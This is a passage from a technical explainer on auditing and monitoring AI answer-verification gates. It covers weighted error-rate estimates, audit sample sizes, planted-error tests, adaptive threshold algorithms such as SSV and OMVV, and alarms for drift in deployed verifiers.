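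The estimated error rate is 296/8,850, or 3.3%, close to the true 3.4%. Without the weights, it would be 15/300, or 5%. The audits also help estimate *f*. The strong check found 700 wrong answers among the escalated ones, so *f* is about 296/(296 + 700), or 30%.

The cardiology study from the first section used this method. A second judge disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims. The medical expert reviewed all 11 and found three wrong, then reviewed 89 of the other 289 and found two wrong. Because the expert reviewed only 89 of those 289 claims, each of the two errors counts as 289/89, or about 3.2 errors. The estimated total is therefore 9.5 errors in 300 claims, or 3.2%. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* states that ignoring the weights would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but its own numbers give 5 errors in the 100 reviewed claims,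 or 5%, which is about 1.6 times the weighted estimate.

Sampling suspicious answers more heavily gives developers more errors to study, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise. In the table, reviewers found 15 errors, while 300 audits spread evenly would have found about ten. Either way, the estimated error rate would typically be off by about one percentage point.

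Auditing too many answers from small groups makes the accuracy estimate worse. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 audits divided equally between the groups, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 4.6 percentage points. When larger groups got proportionally more audits, the typical error fell to 2.5 points. The method worked even though the stated confidence was poorly calibrated, because the confidence was used only to form the groups.

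Each error found in a lightly sampled group has a large effect on the estimate. If reviewers had found four wrong answers among the 200 in the table instead of five, the estimated error rate would have been 2.9%, and with six it would have been 3.8%. Cronin and Vickers give a more extreme example. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the estimated share of cancers missed would have fallen from 43% to 23%. If they had found none, the estimate would have been zero, and medical studies have reported tests as perfect on that basis.

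Reviewers make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that wrong reference answers affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large set of judgements on mathematical steps. An audit of 300 answers may turn up only ten errors, so a second reviewer can easily recheck them all. That reviewer should also recheck some of the answers that passed. Reviewers need access to the full sources, not only the passages given to the verifier, because Gun's models missed covenants outside their selected passages.

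### How many audits are enough

Even a good audit leaves a wide margin. If *n* random audits find a share *e* of wrong answers, the Wilson method gives this 95% interval:

[*e* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Ten errors in 300 audits give an interval of 1.8% to 6.0% for the error rate. The table shows intervals for other sample sizes. Its last column uses the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when *n* audits find no errors. The rule works because, if the true error rate were 3/*n*, the audits would have only about a 5% chance of finding no errors.

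| Audits | Errors found | 95% interval | Upper limit if no errors are found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% | 3% |
| 300 | 10 | 1.8% to 6.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 34 | 2.4% to 4.7% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 102 | 2.8% to 4.1% | 0.1% |

The margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of audits. A service with ten million accepted answers needs about as many audits as one with 10,000 to get the same precision. But a company that wants separate error rates for five types of question needs about 300 audits for each type. At the 2.4 minutes per rating in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, 300 audits would take 12 hours.

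These intervals assume that every accepted answer had the same chance of selection. A weighted sample needs a method that accounts for the weights, such as the bootstrap in the cardiology study. The bootstrap repeatedly redraws the audited claims at random and recalculates the estimate.

When no errors turn up, the meaning of the upper limit 3/*n* depends on what *n* counts. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a strict rule-based checker on 400 responses to mathematics problems, and the checker accepted no wrong ones. This gives an upper limit of 3/400, or 0.75%, on wrong acceptances as a share of all responses. The upper limit on *f* would be higher, because it is 3 divided by the number of wrong responses in the sample.

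Finding no errors is also unlikely unless the gate is very good. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 audits is only 22%. A company that wants to show its error rate is below 1% should therefore plan to audit more than 300 accepted answers.

### Estimating accuracy from the acceptance rate

If a company knows *t* and *f*, it can estimate the generator's accuracy without checking new answers. Solving the first section's coverage formula for *p*, the share of the generator's answers that are correct, gives:

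*p* = (coverage − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

In the worked example, the formula gives (88.5% − 30%)/(95% − 30%) = 90%, which is correct. But it works only while *t* and *f* stay the same. In the earlier example where accuracy fell to 83.75% and *f* rose to 55%, coverage didn't change, so the formula would still give 90%.

Measuring *t* and *f* also takes human labels. Choi and colleagues calculated whether this method needs fewer labels than auditing answers at random. Across 56 pairings of a generator and a verifier on each of two benchmarks, the method saved labels in six pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. Even those savings depend on the company finding enough correct and wrong answers for the measurement at no extra cost.

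A verifier's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness here. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but approving every answer would have been almost as accurate, because GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions. Estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy from Sonnet's verdicts would have taken about four times as many human labels as auditing the answers directly.

### Planting errors

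Random audits of the answers a good verifier accepts rarely find more than a few examples of any particular mistake. To test for a specific mistake, a developer can add it to correct answers and count how many the verifier accepts. This should be done outside live traffic so that no altered answer reaches a user.

Planting errors can reveal a type of error that a verifier never catches. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test with faults planted in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grading software caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 records with a skipped laboratory check. A majority vote of model judges caught 87%, and combining the judges with a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. In nine of 587 unaltered records that the grading software had accepted, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked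 up the laboratory result that would justify the decision.

Planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones, which is their main weakness. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted bugs in the same designs (1.8%). A planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, while a real one is in model-written code that looks right. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that every AI system it tested for reviewing scientific papers also did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions.

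Errors from other models can also make a verifier look better than it is, so Han recommends using the generator's own errors. Developers can collect these by running the generator on difficult questions with known answers. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for detecting false statements by models, calls such data "semi-natural", because the errors are real but the developer chose conditions that make them more likely.

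When errors are planted to test a verifier, someone should confirm that each one really is an error. In RTLReviewBench, most models at first seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one generator, but all of these apparent misses came from three faulty test items. The verifier should also judge the original version of each answer, because a verifier that rejects everything would catch every planted error. *EngTrace* (2025) counts an error as caught only if the judge flags the altered step and not the original. By that standard, its four judges caught at most about a third of the planted conceptual errors in engineering solutions.

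If a company tests a new verifier on real errors from its own records, those errors also have to be weighted. Suppose a company wants to replace the verifier in the worked example. It has 700 wrong answers that the old verifier caught and escalated, and 15 that the old verifier accepted and audits found. The new verifier accepts 70 of the 700 escalated errors. It also accepts five of the ten audited errors weighted at 10 each, and three of the five weighted at 39 each. Its estimated *f* is (70 + 50 + 118)/996, or 24%, compared with 30% for the old verifier. With only 15 audited errors, that difference could easily be chance. But on the escalated errors alone, the new verifier would have looked worse than the old one, with an *f* of 10% instead of zero.

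## Adjusting the thresholds on live traffic

A threshold that passed testing before launch suits the questions, generator and verifier used in that test, and all three can change. Rajput and colleagues found that a stronger generator's mistakes can be harder to catch. Changes in the questions can also make the verifier less reliable. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for cases where an unchanged verifier agrees with people less often because the material it judges has changed.

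*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) describes a verifier that decides whether a stored answer to an old question also fits a similar new one. Training the verifier on a system's own past cases improved results on three public data sets but worsened them on several years of messages to Comcast's support account on Twitter. In the Comcast training period, the stored answer fitted about 1% of the borderline cases, and that share later shifted. A simple statistical test on the labels detected the shift in the fifth of eight later periods. The test raised no alarm on messages to Amazon's support account, where the share stayed stable.

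Updating the verifier can also make a threshold meaningless. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of the same models score machine-learning research proposals. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and a third of the proposals in a pool passed the cut-off with one version but not the other. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each.

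A developer can retest the gate after every known change, but some changes happen without notice. The developer can instead have the thresholds adjust as the results of strong checks come in.

### Selective Strong Verification

Kiyani and colleagues call their method for this Selective Strong Verification (SSV). It keeps an accept threshold and a lower reject threshold on the verifier's score, following the two-threshold theorem, but it doesn't need the score to be calibrated. For each answer:

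1. If the score is above the accept threshold, the gate usually accepts the answer. Occasionally, at random, it requests a strong check instead.
2. If the score is below the reject threshold, the gate usually rejects the answer, again with an occasional random strong check.
3. If the score lies between the thresholds, the gate always requests a strong check.
4. Whenever a strong check runs, its verdict decides whether the gate accepts the answer, and the algorithm updates the thresholds.

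Without the random checks, the algorithm would get no data on which accepted answers were wrong, so it would not raise an accept threshold that was too low.

The accept threshold moves only when a strong check finds a wrong answer:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (*a* − α) / *q*

Here α is the target for *f*, η is the step size, and *a* is 1 if the wrong answer scored above the accept threshold and 0 otherwise. The chance that this answer would get a strong check is *q*, which is 1 between the thresholds and smaller outside them. Dividing by *q* is the inverse-probability weighting from the previous section. If the update would put the accept threshold below the reject threshold, the algorithm sets the two equal.

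The rule for the reject threshold mirrors this one. The threshold moves only when a strong check finds a correct answer, and the adjustment is meant to bring the false-reject rate to a target β. The false-reject rate is the share of correct answers that the gate rejects without a strong check.

### Two updates with numbers

Suppose the target for *f* is 5%, the step size is 0.01 and the accept threshold is 0.90. The gate checks a random 10% of the answers that score above the threshold.

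An answer scores 0.70, which is between the thresholds, and the strong check finds it wrong. The gate did well not to accept it, so the threshold falls slightly:

0.90 + 0.01 × (0 − 0.05) / 1 = 0.8995

The next wrong answer scores 0.95, and a random check happens to catch it. The threshold rises much further:

0.8995 + 0.01 × (1 − 0.05) / 0.1 = 0.9945

The rise is large because the gate checks only one in ten of these answers.

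These moves cancel out on average when *f* is at its 5% target. Suppose 19 of 20 wrong answers score below the threshold and one scores above it. The 19 lower the threshold by 0.0095 in total. The other has a 10% chance of raising it by 0.095, which averages 0.0095. The algorithm therefore moves *f* towards 5% from either side. If a better verifier lowers *f* to 2%, the threshold falls and the gate accepts more answers until *f* is back near 5%.

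### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues proved that, over a stream of any chosen length, *f* and the false-reject rate each stay below their targets plus a slack term, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof requires no assumptions about the questions, the generator or the verifier. The guarantee holds even with a useless verifier because the accept threshold can rise to the top of the scale, which keeps *f* low by accepting very few answers.

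The slack for *f* is:

slack = (1 + 2η/*q*) / (η*N*) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ) / (3*Nq*)

*N* is the number of wrong answers in the stream, whether or not anyone found them, and *q* is now the lowest random-check rate. The table gives the slack in percentage points for a step size of 0.01 and a δ of 5%.

| Wrong answers in the stream | 2% checked at random | 10% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
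| 1,000 | 94 | 43 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 11 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

If a tenth of answers are wrong, it takes 10,000 answers to collect 1,000 wrong ones. At that point, with random checks on 10% of confident answers and a 5% target, the theorem guarantees only that *f* is below 48%. This is a worst-case bound, and actual results are usually much closer to the target, but the bound is of little use in the first months of a small service.

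A limit on *f* doesn't limit the error rate among accepted answers, as explained in the first section. If the generator's share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 40% while *f* stays at 5% and *t* at 95%, the error rate among accepted answers rises from 0.6% to 3.4%. The algorithm doesn't adjust the thresholds, because *f* is still on target. A developer who needs to limit that error rate has to choose α for the hardest mix of questions the system is likely to receive.

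The guarantee also doesn't cover any single topic or period. An *f* of 5% over the whole stream could be 2% on billing questions and 30% on legal ones, or close to zero for six months and 10% for the next six. A developer could keep a separate pair of thresholds for each topic, but each pair would need many wrong answers from its own topic before the slack became small.

The theorem also assumes that the strong check is always right. Suppose reviewers catch every wrong answer below the accept threshold but miss 40% of those above it, because convincing errors fool them too. With a 5% target, the true *f* would settle at about 8%. If reviewers missed every error above the threshold, each wrong answer they found below it would lower the threshold further, and nothing would raise it until the gate began accepting errors that reviewers can recognise.

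### Results on mathematics and puzzles

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV with GPT-4o mini as the generator and DeepSeek-Chat as the verifier. On mathematics problems, the generator produced solutions until the gate accepted one or the attempts ran out. On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, it proposed one digit at a time, and the gate evaluated each one.

The error rates ended close to their targets. With both targets at 5%, *f* finished between 4.7% and 5.3% on three difficulty levels of mathematics and at 5.4% on Sudoku. The thresholds sometimes moved a long way. On Sudoku with 10% targets, the accept threshold fell from 0.90 to 0.80 and the reject threshold rose from 0.10 to 0.24. Step sizes and starting thresholds differed between tests, and a company would have to choose its own without knowing in advance which work best.

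The next table shows how the targets affected the Sudoku results.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every digit | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 0.1% | 43.1% | 3.31 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| No strong checks | 33.6% | 0 |

With a 1% target, the system solved almost as many puzzles as with a strong check on every digit and used 46% fewer strong checks. Tightening the target to 0.1% required more checks and solved no more puzzles. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the verifier's scores were less decisive, the reduction was smaller. SSV solved 60% of the problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while running a strong check on every solution solved 63.5% with 2.8 per problem.

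The strong checks in these tests were unusually reliable because they used an answer key, which a reviewer in a real service does not have. For mathematics, GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one, and for Sudoku a program looked up the solution.

### Learning which verifier to consult

SSV uses the same verifier for every answer, but a cheap verifier may be good enough for easy questions and too weak for hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen extended SSV to several verifiers with Online Multi-Verifier Verification (OMVV). For each answer, OMVV runs only one verifier, picked at random. It gradually raises the chance of picking the verifiers that have done well.

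It measures how well a verifier did with a loss that combines accuracy and cost:

loss = λ × (score − result)² + (1 − λ) × cost

The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to cost. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two verifiers cost 0.1 and 0.2 per call. If they score a wrong answer at 0.9 and 0.3, their losses are 0.455 and 0.145, so the more expensive verifier did better. If they score a correct answer at 0.90 and 0.95, their losses are 0.055 and 0.101, so the cheaper one did better.

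The score in this formula is the logistic combination of the verifier's raw score and sample agreement. OMVV keeps separate coefficients for each verifier and refits them as strong checks supply new labels. Each verifier also has its own two thresholds, which OMVV adjusts with the SSV rule.

Every verifier starts with the same weight, and its chance of being picked is its share of the total weight. After each answer, OMVV multiplies each weight by exp(−η_H × estimated loss), where η_H is a second step size. The cost part of the loss is available for every verifier. OMVV can estimate the accuracy part only for the verifier it picked, and only if a strong check ran, so it divides that part by the probability that both happen.

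Suppose OMVV is equally likely to pick either verifier and picks the cheap one. The strong check then finds that an undecided answer with a score of 0.6 is wrong. The cheap verifier's estimated loss is 0.5 × 0.36 / 0.5 + 0.05, or 0.41, and the other's is 0.10. If η_H is 0.1, the chance that OMVV picks the cheap verifier next time falls from 50% to 49.2%.

In OMVV, an answer above the accept threshold stays accepted whatever a random check finds, and the result is used only to update the system. The check can therefore happen after the answer is delivered, whereas in SSV the user has to wait for it.

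Hajihashemi and Shen proved a bound like SSV's on *f* and the false-reject rate, but with a larger slack because the wrong answers are spread over several verifiers. They also proved that OMVV's average loss approaches or beats that of the best single verifier as the stream gets longer. The theorem doesn't guarantee that switching between verifiers will beat always using the best one.

### OMVV against a single verifier

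The experiments used two small open models as verifiers, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, and compared OMVV with SSV running on each alone. Both targets were 20%. The error rates for the MATH problems are in an earlier section, and the table shows those for the other three data sets.

| | Logic puzzles | Trivia | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, SSV with 1.5B verifier | 55.6% | 40.3% | 48.1% |
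| *f*, SSV with 3B verifier | 83.6% | 32.5% | 25.6% |
| *f*, OMVV | 18.4% | 19.9% | 13.8% |
| Questions solved, better SSV run | 75.0% | 80.5% | 93.8% |
| Questions solved, OMVV | 85.5% | 83.3% | 96.7% |

SSV with a single verifier missed its 20% target for *f* on every data set, sometimes by a wide margin. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the streams contained at most 1,000 to 3,000 answers, so the slack was probably dozens of percentage points. But the misses show that SSV can let through most wrong answers for a long time if the verifier is weak and the thresholds start in the wrong place.

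Switching between verifiers may explain only a small part of OMVV's advantage. On MATH, when easy and hard problems came in long blocks, the chance of picking the cheap verifier fell from 55% on easy problems to 19% on hard ones. When easy and hard problems alternated one by one, OMVV could not match the verifier to the problem, because the weights depend only on past results. It still solved 72.5% of the problems with an *f* of 13.9%, almost the same as with blocks of 100. Sample agreement, which the original SSV procedure doesn't use, more likely explains most of the improvement.

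The cost savings also depend on the prices in the experiment, where a strong check cost only five to ten times as much as a verifier call. If a person does the strong check, the number of strong checks determines the cost. With the 3B verifier, OMVV requested more of them than SSV on three of the four data sets. On MATH, it requested them for 19.5% of answers, compared with 14.3% for SSV. The extra checks may well be worth paying for, because the 3B verifier accepted many wrong answers on its own. But a developer should probably add sample agreement to one good verifier before building a system that switches between several.

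### How often to check and how fast to move

Random checks on accepted answers can also serve as audits, so a company can reasonably start by checking enough answers to get the number of audits it needs. If a gate accepts 8,850 answers a week, checking 3.4% of them gives about 300 audits. A company with less traffic needs to check a higher percentage to learn as much in the same time.

The step size should depend on the random-check rate, because one caught error can raise the accept threshold by almost η/*q*. In the worked example, a single error raised the threshold by 0.095, almost to the top of the scale. The gate would then escalate nearly everything until strong checks had found 190 wrong answers below the threshold, which would take about 1,900 answers if a tenth are wrong. A step size of 0.002 would limit the rise to 0.019. Even that is too much if most scores lie between 0.97 and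 0.99, so the developer should look at how the scores are spread before choosing a step size.

Small steps also make the algorithm slow to correct a bad starting point. Kiyani and colleagues used step sizes from 0.005 to 0.05 for the accept threshold. A company can use smaller steps if its starting threshold has passed a pre-launch test, because that threshold needs less correction.

It is also safer to let the algorithm raise the accept threshold freely but not lower it below the tested value. SSV's bound on *f* still holds with this floor, since the algorithm already uses the reject threshold as a floor. If the verifier improves, the gate will escalate more answers than necessary until a new test justifies a lower threshold.

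### When to stop accepting automatically

Moving thresholds can keep up with gradual changes. Before a planned change to the generator, the verifier or its prompt, the developer should retest the gate and keep the old version running until the new one passes. For a new verifier, Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples and three questions, in this order:

- Does the new version give most examples the same score, or fail to separate good from bad? If so, don't use it.
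- Has the order of the examples changed by more than repeated runs of the same version would change it? If so, score everything again, because no recalibration can restore the old order.
- Have the scores only moved up or down? If so, recalibrate.

A small set of examples can understate how much two verifier models differ. Scores from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for 12.5% of the fixed examples but for 33% of the larger pool. Recalibrating on the fixed examples reduced disagreement in the larger pool only to 19%, so a gate still needs a full test on its own traffic.

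The company needs an alarm based on strong checks to detect changes that nobody announced. The alarm should use a method designed for continuous checking, because repeating an ordinary statistical test after every new label adds another chance of a false alarm each time. In simulations in *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), an ordinary test repeated this way at the usual 5% level raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for a method designed for continuous checking.

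Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe another alarm that remains valid however often someone looks at it. It goes off when

lower bound on the average error since launch > upper bound on the error before launch + tolerance

The method tightens the bounds by adding labels from a model and using the true labels to correct that model's mistakes. In a test on a question-answering model, each step supplied one true label and 15 model-written ones. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm went off about 220 true labels later, at about step 500. With true labels alone, it went off at about step 530. The delay would be longer after a long period of low error, because the average covers the whole period since launch. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*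 (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library with a similar monitor for weekly batches.

Each main topic should have its own alarm. In Li's simulations, a mild decline confined to one topic never triggered an alarm based on all topics together, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the answers. Separate alarms could detect the decline with the same number of checks by the strong judge.

If the strong check is itself a model, an alarm may mean that the strong check has changed. Li has the current strong judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples with human labels. Changes in the product can't affect those scores, so a shift in them suggests that the judge has changed. With 200 examples, and one rescored for every five answers, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one data set and 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 answers.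 With 50 examples rescored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each data set.

If the accept threshold climbs steadily, the verifier is probably getting worse at recognising wrong answers, even though *f* may still be close to its target.

After an alarm, the gate should escalate every answer on the affected topic, or withhold answers if reviewers can't keep up. The strong checks from this period provide the labels needed to refit the calibration and choose new thresholds. Automatic acceptance should resume only after the new rule passes the binomial test on fresh labels.
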